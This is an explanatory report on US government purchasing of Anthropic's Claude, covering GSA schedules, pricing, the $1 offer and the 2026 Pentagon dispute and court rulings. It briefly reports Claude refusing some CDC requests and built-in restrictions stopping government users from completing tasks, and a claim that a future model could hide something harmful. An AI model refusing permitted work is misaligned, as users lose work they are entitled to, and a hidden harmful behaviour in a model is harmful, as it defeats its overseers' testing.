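# Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with the US General Services Administration: 40% off Claude for federal, state and local government

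## How US governments buy AI services

On 27 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US government bodies can buy from, announced a 40% discount on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments can use the discount and pay for what they use, with no minimum spend. The agreement replaced an August 2025 offer that gave federal agencies Claude for $1.

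An agreement like this sets a price. To buy at that price, each agency has to place its own order, under purchasing rules that cover ordinary goods such as office chairs as well as AI.

### GSA, the Schedule and the resellers

GSA is the federal government's landlord and central purchasing office. It reports managing over 360 million rentable square feet of property and overseeing more than $110 billion in products and services under federal contracts. One of its main purchasing tools is the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a standing catalogue of commercial products and services at prices GSA negotiated in advance. (Regulations use an older name, the Federal Supply Schedule.) The catalogue has twelve categories, which range from furniture and janitorial services to cloud computing and AI. GSA (2026) lists federal agencies and state, local and tribal governments among the buyers. In 2025 GSA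 added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the catalogue.

To join the catalogue, a vendor submits an offer. GSA's contracting officers check its finances, its record on past contracts and its business ethics, and compare its prices with competitors' contracts and with past prices. A successful vendor gets a five-year contract, which GSA can extend three times, by five years each time. The Schedule saves time over a full negotiated procurement because an agency that orders later does not have to repeat most of these checks.

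Many software makers sell through a reseller, which lists their products under its own Schedule contract, takes the agency's order and sends the invoice. Claude's reseller has been Carahsoft, which specialises in selling technology to governments. Carahsoft told buyers that the $1 deal was available only on its own GSA Schedule. Anthropic's sales team also sold directly to agencies, but Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* directed customers who needed a GSA-approved contract to Carahsoft. Resellers may also provide security-cleared staff, arrange payment terms or connect the new software to an agency's older systems.

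### What OneGov changed

Agencies treated the Schedule price as a starting point and each negotiated its own discount, so they often paid different prices for identical software. In April 2025 GSA started OneGov, a programme in which it negotiates with a technology company once, on behalf of the whole government. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* says OneGov has the government act "as one buyer for common IT needs", and counts 19 agreements in the first nine months. GSA's bargaining power comes from federal IT spending, which *OneGov IT*, its catalogue of the agreements, puts at more than $100 billion a year. The catalogue listed 23 discounts in August 2026.

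GSA wants to deal directly with AI makers, partly to remove resellers' hidden margins. But many of the early offers went through resellers, which GSA calls a deliberate transition period. In late November 2026, GSA was still telling buyers of Claude to contact a reseller on its *Buy SI* page for agencies ("SI" stands for super intelligence, GSA's current term for AI).

GSA says OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion since it began. Any such figure depends on assumptions about what agencies would have bought, and at what price, without the deals.

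Under OneGov, agencies must still compare suppliers, obtain quotes and document their choice. GSA cites this requirement in response to concerns that governmentwide deals could lead to vendor lock-in, where an agency depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much. How much the requirement protects agencies depends on how they handle each order.

### One order, from need to signature

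Suppose a federal benefits office wants a language model to sort its backlog of letters and draft replies, and expects to spend $200,000 in the first year.

GSA's *Buy SI* advises agencies to define the task before they look at vendors, and to try a tool with a small group of users first. Agencies can evaluate models on GSA's USAi service. The buying office brings in the agency's chief information officer and the officials responsible for AI, data, security and privacy. Security staff check that the cloud service has federal authorisation or is getting it. The agency must also give the system its own "authority to operate", a formal decision to accept the remaining risk.

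What comes next depends on the size of the order. Two thresholds matter, and the *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*, an official list, gives their ordinary values since October 2025: *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* has $15,000 for a "micro-purchase" and $350,000 for a "simplified acquisition". GSA's *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule* attaches a procedure to each band:

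| Value of the order | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | Order from any Schedule contractor that can meet the need |
| $15,000 to $350,000 | Compare at least three contractors, or request quotes |
| Above $350,000 | Request quotes openly, or from enough contractors to expect three |

A $200,000 purchase puts the benefits office in the middle band. If it wants something clearly defined at a fixed price, such as a subscription, it can compare three contractors' listings on GSA Advantage, GSA's online shop. If the work needs a fuller description or has no fixed price, the office must either send a request for quotation to at least three contractors or publish one on eBuy, GSA's online tool for these requests.

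The wording of a request affects who can compete for it. If an agency asks for "a model that can sort and answer letters", Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can all compete through their sellers. If it asks for Claude by name, it must first show that Claude in particular is essential and that similar products cannot meet the need. Several resellers might then compete to supply Claude. If only one can, the order becomes a sole-source award, a contract given to one vendor without open competition, and needs a written justification. Above $350,000, that justification must fit one of five exceptions in law, such as unusual urgency or a unique product, and the agency must normally publish it within 14 days of the award. The 40% discount is a reason to consider Claude, but it does not excuse an agency from considering other products.

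Once quotes arrive, the office can talk to the bidders and ask them to go below the Schedule price. It needs no formal scoring system. *Updates to MAS Ordering Procedures* (Calhoun and Tekus, 2026) lists the end of evaluation plans and scoring among the main changes in GSA's rewritten rules, which took effect in November 2025. The office checks a federal database for companies barred from government work, then picks the quote with the best value, which need not be the cheapest. Its contracting officer signs the order and notifies the losing bidders, who get a short explanation if they ask within three days.

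### Tokens and three ways to charge

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a short word or a piece of a longer one. The total number of tokens read and written roughly measures the computing work. Vendors usually quote prices per million tokens and charge a higher rate for the tokens the model writes than for those it reads.

AI companies have charged governments in three ways. A fee per agency covers everyone at the agency; xAI, for example, offers its Grok model at $0.42 per agency. With a fee per user, or "seat", the agency pays for each person with an account, however much that person uses the service. With consumption-based pricing, the agency pays for the tokens used.

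The two cases below compare three invented prices for an agency with 1,000 staff: $1 per agency for a year, $20 per user per month, or $10 per million tokens of any kind. In the first case, each person uses a million tokens a month. In the second, 50 of the 1,000 are programmers who use 40 million each because they have the model work through large bodies of code.

| Pricing | Yearly cost, even use | Yearly cost with 50 heavy users |
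|---|---|---|
| Per agency | $1 | $1 |
| Per user | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Consumption-based | $120,000 | $354,000 |

If all staff use the service equally, paying by token costs half as much as paying by user. When programmers are included, it becomes the most expensive of the three payment methods, and 5% of the staff account for about two-thirds of the bill. The comparison is somewhat less clear in real contracts because vendors often cap how much one seat can use.

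The heavy-user problem is familiar in business. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tracy Woo of the analyst firm Forrester, who warned that "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs". Gartner, another analyst firm, complained that vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. Unpredictable bills are especially awkward for federal agencies, which can spend only what Congress has appropriated. GSA tells agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. Anthropic added similar controls to its government product in July 2026. Agencies buy usage in fixed increments with a hard cap, and administrators get a warning before the balance runs low, according to *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (Anthropic, 2026). An agency that reaches its cap loses service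 instead of overspending, which is easier to defend to an auditor but interrupts people in the middle of a task.

### The three Claude products

Claude Enterprise is Anthropic's commercial product for large organisations. Staff use it to draft, research and analyse documents. According to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve* (2026), it also includes Claude Code, which writes and changes software, and Claude Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks. Administrators can manage accounts centrally and view a log of activity. The product runs on the same infrastructure that Anthropic's business customers use and receives new features first. Anthropic has recommended it to agencies that work only with public information and considers it suitable for most state and local uses.

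Claude for Government is a separate version for sensitive but unclassified work. It runs in an isolated environment with federal security authorisation, and it can display the banners some offices need to mark a document's sensitivity. Some new features arrive later because they need a compliance review first. Claude Code and Cowork, for instance, reached Claude for Government only in July 2026, as a public test version.

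The Claude API (application programming interface) lets an agency's own software send text to Claude and get text back, without a chat window. The benefits office in the example might build a system that sends each incoming letter to Claude, gets back a category and a draft reply, and shows both to a caseworker. Agencies can get this access from Anthropic or through a cloud service, either Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

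### FedRAMP and Impact Levels

The choice between these products often depends on security authorisation. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an assessor tests a cloud service against a standard set of security controls, and agencies can reuse the result instead of each examining the service from scratch.

The FedRAMP level depends on how much harm a breach or failure could do. FedRAMP Moderate is for systems where the harm would be serious, which includes a large part of ordinary government work. FedRAMP High requires more controls and is for systems where the harm could be severe or catastrophic, as with some law enforcement, health and emergency services. Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* tell customers to use a FedRAMP-authorised version for personal data, health records and "controlled unclassified information", which is material that is not secret but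 that law or policy requires agencies to protect.

An authorisation applies to a cloud service, not to the models that run in it. An agency may therefore be allowed to use a Claude model for health records in one service but not in another. Anthropic's products have different levels of authorisation.

The Defense Department adds its own scale, the Impact Levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, and level 5 covers more sensitive controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. The department no longer uses levels 1 and 3. A FedRAMP authorisation helps a company qualify for an Impact Level, but a military office still has to check that the service holds the level the office's data requires.

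### The policy behind the purchases

GSA says its AI agreements support three federal policy documents. America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, calls for faster adoption of AI across government. The other two are memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent to agencies in April 2025. M-25-21, on the use of AI, requires agencies to name a chief AI officer, remove obstacles to adoption and apply minimum safeguards where an AI system could seriously affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22, on buying AI, directs agencies to keep vendors from training their models on non-public government data without consent, and to guard against vendor lock-in by writing contracts with clear prices and a way to move data to another supplier.

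## The $1 offer of August 2025 and its first users

On 5 August 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule. Federal agencies and state and local governments could now order all three, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA hoped the listing would lead to wide adoption. Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA was looking for models with "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias", in line with the Trump administration's policy on buying AI.

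Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* promised agencies "unique pricing" but gave no figure. Axios reported the same day, citing a source close to Anthropic, that the company planned to charge the federal government as little as $1, that the price might vary by agency, and that the government did not know about the offer yet.

On 6 August, GSA (2025) published an agreement with OpenAI for ChatGPT at $1, and Anthropic's followed on 12 August. The trade publication Washington Technology, in *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches*, described Anthropic as following in OpenAI's footsteps. But if the Axios source was right, Anthropic had settled on the $1 price before OpenAI's announcement.

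### What the offer included

The $1 offer covered Claude for Enterprise (now Claude Enterprise) and Claude for Government. GSA said participating agencies would have them for up to a year, including new models as Anthropic released them. Anthropic would also provide technical support to help agencies fit Claude into their work.

The offer was open to all three branches of the federal government, whereas GSA listed OpenAI's for the executive branch only. Executive agencies could order Claude through the Schedule immediately. Congress and the courts first had to approve its use and then buy it through their own contracts.

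*GSA OneGov Initiative*, the purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft, limited agencies to the Haiku and Sonnet models, a restriction that GSA left out of its announcement. This excluded Opus, the largest and most expensive Claude model at the time, even though both GSA and Carahsoft advertised access to Anthropic's "frontier models".

The other limit was a fixed end date of 10 August 2026 for both the offer and the access, no matter when an agency joined. An agency that started in December 2025 would have had about eight months for its dollar if Anthropic had not later extended the offer.

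State and local governments were not eligible for the $1 price. They could buy Claude through the Schedule or from Anthropic, but Anthropic told them to ask its sales team for pricing. The offer also excluded the Defense Department, since Carahsoft restricted the executive branch part to civilian departments and agencies. Anthropic was already part of a separate Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, along with OpenAI and Google, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025).

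### Per agency or per user

GSA's own pages differ on whether the $1 price was per agency or per user. Its August 2025 announcement gave the price as "$1 Per Agency", but its May 2026 list of agreements, *OneGov Agreements* (2026), gives it as $1 per user. Reporters used both versions. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, called it a "$1 per user deal" and cited GSA's website.

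The price was almost certainly $1 per agency. Anthropic described it to customers as "$1 per agency (unlimited seats)", which rules out a charge per user. Carahsoft, which took the orders, also priced the offer per organisation. Both companies were selling the product, so they had good reason to state the price correctly.

GSA's list probably has the same mistake twice, since it also gives ChatGPT's price as $1 per user. The trade publication MeriTalk called both offers "dollar-per-agency deals" when they came out. A change in the terms is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic told customers that the per-agency price would last through August 2026.

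Suppose a department has 60,000 staff and wants an account for each of them. These are the costs for a year, with the invented commercial price of $20 per user per month from the earlier example for comparison:

| Price | Cost for 60,000 staff |
|---|---|
| $1 per agency | $1 |
| $1 per user | $60,000 |
| $20 per user per month | $14.4 million |

Either version of the offer would have been very cheap for a large department, so the difference matters more for how the department buys than for what it pays. A $60,000 order is above the micro-purchase limit, so the department would have to compare contractors or request quotes. With a $1 order, it can skip that step and has no financial reason to ration accounts, because additional accounts are free.

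The word "agency" is ambiguous, since a department such as Health and Human Services (HHS) contains many agencies. This hardly affects the cost, because if every agency inside HHS had paid the $1 separately, the total would still have been a few dollars.

### Why Anthropic charged so little

GSA presented the agreement as a way to carry out America's AI Action Plan. It said Claude would help agencies modernise their operations and get better results for taxpayers, and that the United States was setting the standard for how governments adopt AI. These reasons for the government to want Claude do not explain why a company would sell it for $1.

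Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the offer by saying that government institutions needed the most capable and secure AI tools, and that wider use of Claude would help the country keep its competitive advantage. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, said the government "shouldn't have to choose between capability and affordability".

Outside observers saw a commercial motive. The analyst firm Constellation Research thought Anthropic and OpenAI were both betting on profitable government contracts later. Axios pointed out that the government is a very large customer whose choices can influence other industries. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) also described the cheap offers as attempts to win wide uptake.

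The terms fit that reading fairly well. Anthropic offered help with adoption and unlimited accounts, but only for a limited time. After that, an agency that relied on Claude would have to pay more or give it up. Restricting the offer to smaller models would also have limited Anthropic's costs. None of this rules out the reasons Anthropic gave, since a company can want to help the government and also want its business.

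Within days, Ask Sage, a competitor that helps organisations use AI products, protested both $1 agreements to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears disputes over federal contracts. Wakeman (2025) reported in *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company argued the agreements avoided competition, broke pricing rules for commercial products, failed federal security requirements and would cause vendor lock-in.

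The security complaint was stronger against Claude for Enterprise than against Claude for Government, which had FedRAMP High authorisation through a cloud service run by the software company Palantir. Anthropic was still seeking FedRAMP Moderate authorisation for Claude for Enterprise in October 2026, although agencies may buy a service before its authorisation is complete. Agencies used the offers despite the protests, and HHS later adopted both ChatGPT and Claude.

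### The rollout at HHS

In early December 2025, HHS made Claude for Government available to its whole workforce. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill announced it in an email to staff, according to Alder's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. Employees had already been able to use ChatGPT for about two months, and O'Neill suggested that they try either one or "ask both and compare the responses". He wrote that staff could enter information with "minimal restrictions" while still complying with federal security and privacy rules.

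The rollout was part of a wider effort. In the same week, HHS (2025) published an AI strategy that focused on its internal operations and called for a single AI infrastructure for the whole department.

O'Neill's email did not explain how HHS was paying for Claude, but in March 2026 FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* named HHS among the agencies that had accepted the $1 offer. FedScoop could not determine how many others had.

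Everyone at HHS could use Claude, but it is much less clear how many did. The best figure comes from an unnamed HHS leader, who told The Hill that thousands of employees were using Anthropic products when the department cut off access (*‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo*, 2026). HHS did so after President Trump ordered agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using the products. The HHS leader also said staff lost chats and coding projects, which suggests that at least some had used Claude for more than occasional questions.

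That figure probably includes people who did not depend on the December rollout. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, could use Claude through the agency's own AI tool, Elsa. An FDA employee told NOTUS, in *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, that Claude was by far the most useful of the available AI tools for reviewing studies, writing regulatory documents and programming in R, a language for statistics. This is one anonymous opinion, though from someone who had several tools to compare.

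The employee also said that losing Claude would wipe out 18 months of work, which would mean the work began about a year before the $1 offer. FDA staff could still open Claude in Elsa just after HHS shut off departmentwide access, so Elsa's access was evidently separate.

### Other federal users

By early 2026, Claude was in use or on trial at many other agencies. FedScoop reviewed the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had published for 2025 and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The true share was almost certainly higher, because the lists leave out the Defense Department, national security uses and most research, and some agencies do not name the model behind a tool. The Treasury did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic's products.

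The examples below come from FedScoop's review and from Axios.

| Agency | What Claude was for | Scale or stage |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Writing software, mostly with Claude Code | About 100 engineers |
| State Department | Summaries, drafting and translation in StateChat, a chatbot that uses several companies' models | Thousands of StateChat users |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafting and support for decisions | Early testing |
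| NASA | Document editing, help with code and work on controlled information, in two chatbots | One pilot, one planned |
| Veterans Affairs | Reviewing possible cybersecurity incidents | In use through another company's product |
| International Trade Administration | Reports and charts for policy research | Planned |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | General access for staff | Available across a laboratory of nearly 10,000 people |

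Much of this use probably did not come through the $1 offer. StateChat relied on Palantir, and Veterans Affairs used Claude through an Andesite AI product that ran on Amazon's cloud. Livermore had its own contract with Anthropic. NASA had put Claude inside its own chatbots, which normally requires the API, and the offer did not list the API. The Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management are more likely to have used the offer, but neither told FedScoop how it had paid.

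Anthropic has published growth rates for its government business but not the underlying user numbers. In October 2026, it said that usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. By that figure, usage in October 2025, two months into the $1 offer and before the HHS rollout, was only about 5% of its level a year later, so the very low price had not led to heavy use straight away.

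The company also said that Claude for Government had about eight times as many weekly users as in February 2026. That comparison is harder to interpret because HHS and other agencies began shutting off Claude at the very end of February, and Anthropic did not say whether it counted the February users before or after that.

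## The Pentagon dispute and federal use of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Eight months later, GSA signed a wider agreement with the company than its 2025 agreement. It could do so because a federal court in California had blocked the order in March, and the one ban that has survived in court applies only to the Defense Department.

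### What the two sides disagreed about

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration and the court papers call the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. For a long time the department did not treat these limits as a security problem. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

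The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

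Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. He objected to surveillance partly because Congress had not written the existing rules with AI in mind, so a promise to follow them might still permit surveillance on a scale that nobody had considered.

The department argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Hegseth called this control "veto power" over military operations. Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The limits were only contractual, as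 Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

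### The order and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that agencies must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with six months for the Defense Department and similar users to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude in its payroll office.

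A supply-chain risk designation allows the government to exclude a supplier whose products could expose its systems to spying or sabotage. Hegseth made two such designations on 3 March, under different laws, and Anthropic received notice of both the next day. One used section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, which covers the Defense Department's national security systems. The other used section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) carefully distinguished the two in its later appeal brief, and much of the subsequent litigation depends on the difference.

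On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here". But on 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What GSA and other agencies did

On 27 February, within hours of Trump's post, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi, GSA's testing service. GSA did not mention OneGov in the announcement, but Axios reported that its acquisition commissioner, Josh Gruenbaum, said the same day that the $1 OneGov agreement was terminated. Agencies therefore lost both the discount and the usual contract for buying Claude.

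Other agencies acted almost as fast. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff received a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended Claude for Government. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block the company's tools with firewalls. HHS cut off Claude departmentwide and asked employees to look for alternatives.

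The FDA also began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini because of Trump's order, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). The federal court for the Northern District of California recorded that an Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its FDA work. This may well be the same change, although the court did not name the tool. A contractor that has rebuilt a system around another model has no particular reason to switch back just because a court lifts the ban.

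More than a hundred corporate customers also contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### The March injunction and GSA's reversal

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation in the federal district court for Northern California. It had to challenge the section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because Congress allows only that court to review such decisions.

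On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported that the injunction halted both the designation challenged in her court and Trump's ban on federal use. The Defense Department could still stop using Claude and move to another supplier by lawful means.

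On 3 April, GSA withdrew its February announcement and said it was restoring Anthropic's technology to its position before 27 February. It promised to offer Claude in GSA Chat, in its "external facing services" and on the Schedule. The external services presumably include USAi, since other agencies use it. GSA again did not mention OneGov, but a return to the earlier position would include the $1 offer, and GSA's May list of agreements had Claude at $1. The delisting lasted five weeks according to GSA's announcements, though individual listings may have taken a little longer to reappear.

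GSA said it reversed course because of the injunction, so the reversal alone is poor evidence that the administration had changed its mind. The steps officials took without a court order are better evidence. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on 17 April Amodei discussed collaborating on Mythos with senior White House officials. The Northern District of California cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. By October, HHS was planning a contract to continue its "existing Claude deployment".

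In June, the Commerce Department also put export controls on two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and access to them stopped. *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 30 June that the controls on Fable 5 had been lifted, after two weeks of work with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had updated the filters that detect and block dangerous hacking requests, including known tricks for getting round its safeguards. The concern was misuse by customers, which is largely separate from the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic restricted its customers too much.

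### Why two courts reached opposite results

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive to Anthropic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they weighed what they saw as a contained financial loss for one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. From then on, civilian agencies could buy Claude while the Defense Department excluded it, and later rulings did not change this.

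Lin gave her final ruling in California on 27 August, and the Associated Press (2026) reported it the following day. She found for Anthropic on almost everything:

- The government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, which violated the First Amendment.
- It had given the company no chance to respond before imposing the penalties, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
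- The section 3252 designation did not meet the law's own definition of a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth had skipped required steps and given implausible reasons.
- No law allowed Hegseth to forbid defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business.

Lin struck down the designation and Hegseth's boycott, granted a permanent injunction, and refused the government's request to delay it by a week. Anthropic lost its broader argument that the president had no authority to give such an order. The ruling therefore protects the company from this ban because of the reasons behind it, but does not settle whether a president could order agencies to drop a supplier for other reasons.

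On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on the designation before it, upholding the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The majority found no First Amendment violation because, in its view, the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards, which section 4713 permits in urgent cases.

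Both rulings can stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government relied on this distinction in September. It told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions" and that Anthropic's win in California did not help the company in Washington.

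| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What Hegseth used it for | Excluding Anthropic from national security systems | Excluding Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
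| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

The wording matters because it is hard to call an American company an "adversary" for turning down a contract clause, but the company is plainly a "person". Training a restriction into a model is also easier to describe as manipulating the product than as subverting it.

The different laws only partly explain the rulings, because the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin relied on Michael's memorandum of 2 March, the department's main justification for the section 3252 designation. In it, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that no one at the department had recorded a supply-chain concern in the two years the contract limits had been in place.

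The two courts drew different conclusions from similar incidents. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. It said the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin discussed what appears to be the same episode. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software supplier, but nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

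The government's account of the danger also changed during the California case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Its lawyers then argued that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. That is possible in principle, but the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

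Lin's account of the facts seems stronger, mainly because Michael's own memorandum makes it difficult to believe that Anthropic's public statements played no part. The D.C. Circuit is more persuasive on the narrower point that a military has good reason to buy something else if it cannot be sure a model will do what it asks. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, accepted this at the May hearing, where he argued that the department could decline to buy Claude without attaching a damaging label to the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that judges doubted his case.

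Commentators outside the case also criticized the September ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had used a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law, when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that other contractors might become more careful about publicly airing disputes with the department.

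### What Defense Department buyers can do now

As of early December 2026, the section 4713 exclusion still prevents military offices from ordering Claude, either from Anthropic or through a reseller. GSA's discount does not change that. Contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department, but they can use it in other work because Lin struck down Hegseth's wider boycott. The aircraft maker from the earlier example could use Claude to write software for an airliner but not for a fighter jet.

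It is less clear how completely the department has stopped using Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice. But government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began deploying Mythos in April.

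The exclusion may not last, because on 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected them to grant the request, since the full court had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but a split decision on a new question is a plausible candidate for rehearing. In California, the government had appealed against the March injunction, and the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

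Even if Anthropic won completely, the department would not have to buy anything from it. Both sides accept that the department can choose its own supplier, and Hegseth's January instruction requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Unless he relaxes that rule or Anthropic gives up its last two limits, military offices will probably keep buying from its competitors.

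## The end of the $1 offers and the change to payment by use

Civilian agencies could buy Claude again from April 2026, but the $1 price lasted only a few more months. In September and October, OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their $1 offers with discounts on tokens, and GSA began charging agencies for its own AI platform. Meanwhile, HHS announced that it would buy Claude without a competition, saying that no other product would meet its needs. One expert on government purchasing thought this looked like the vendor lock-in that analysts had warned about since 2025.

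### Three end dates

The $1 offer for Claude had three successive end dates. The first, 10 August 2026, appeared on Carahsoft's web page for buyers, *OneGov Initiative*, and was two days short of a year after the announcement. Carahsoft later reissued its purchase guide with much the same terms and a new end date of 30 September. That was the last day of the federal financial year, and the cheap offers for ChatGPT and Gemini were due to end the same day. On 17 September, GSA changed the date on its website to 31 October. Will reported this change and called 30 September the original date, but it was already an extension.

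GSA did not immediately explain the extra month. OpenAI had announced its new agreement a week earlier, so the extension was most likely meant to cover the time Anthropic needed to negotiate its own.

Access ended with the offer, so an agency that did nothing would lose the service rather than move automatically to a higher price.

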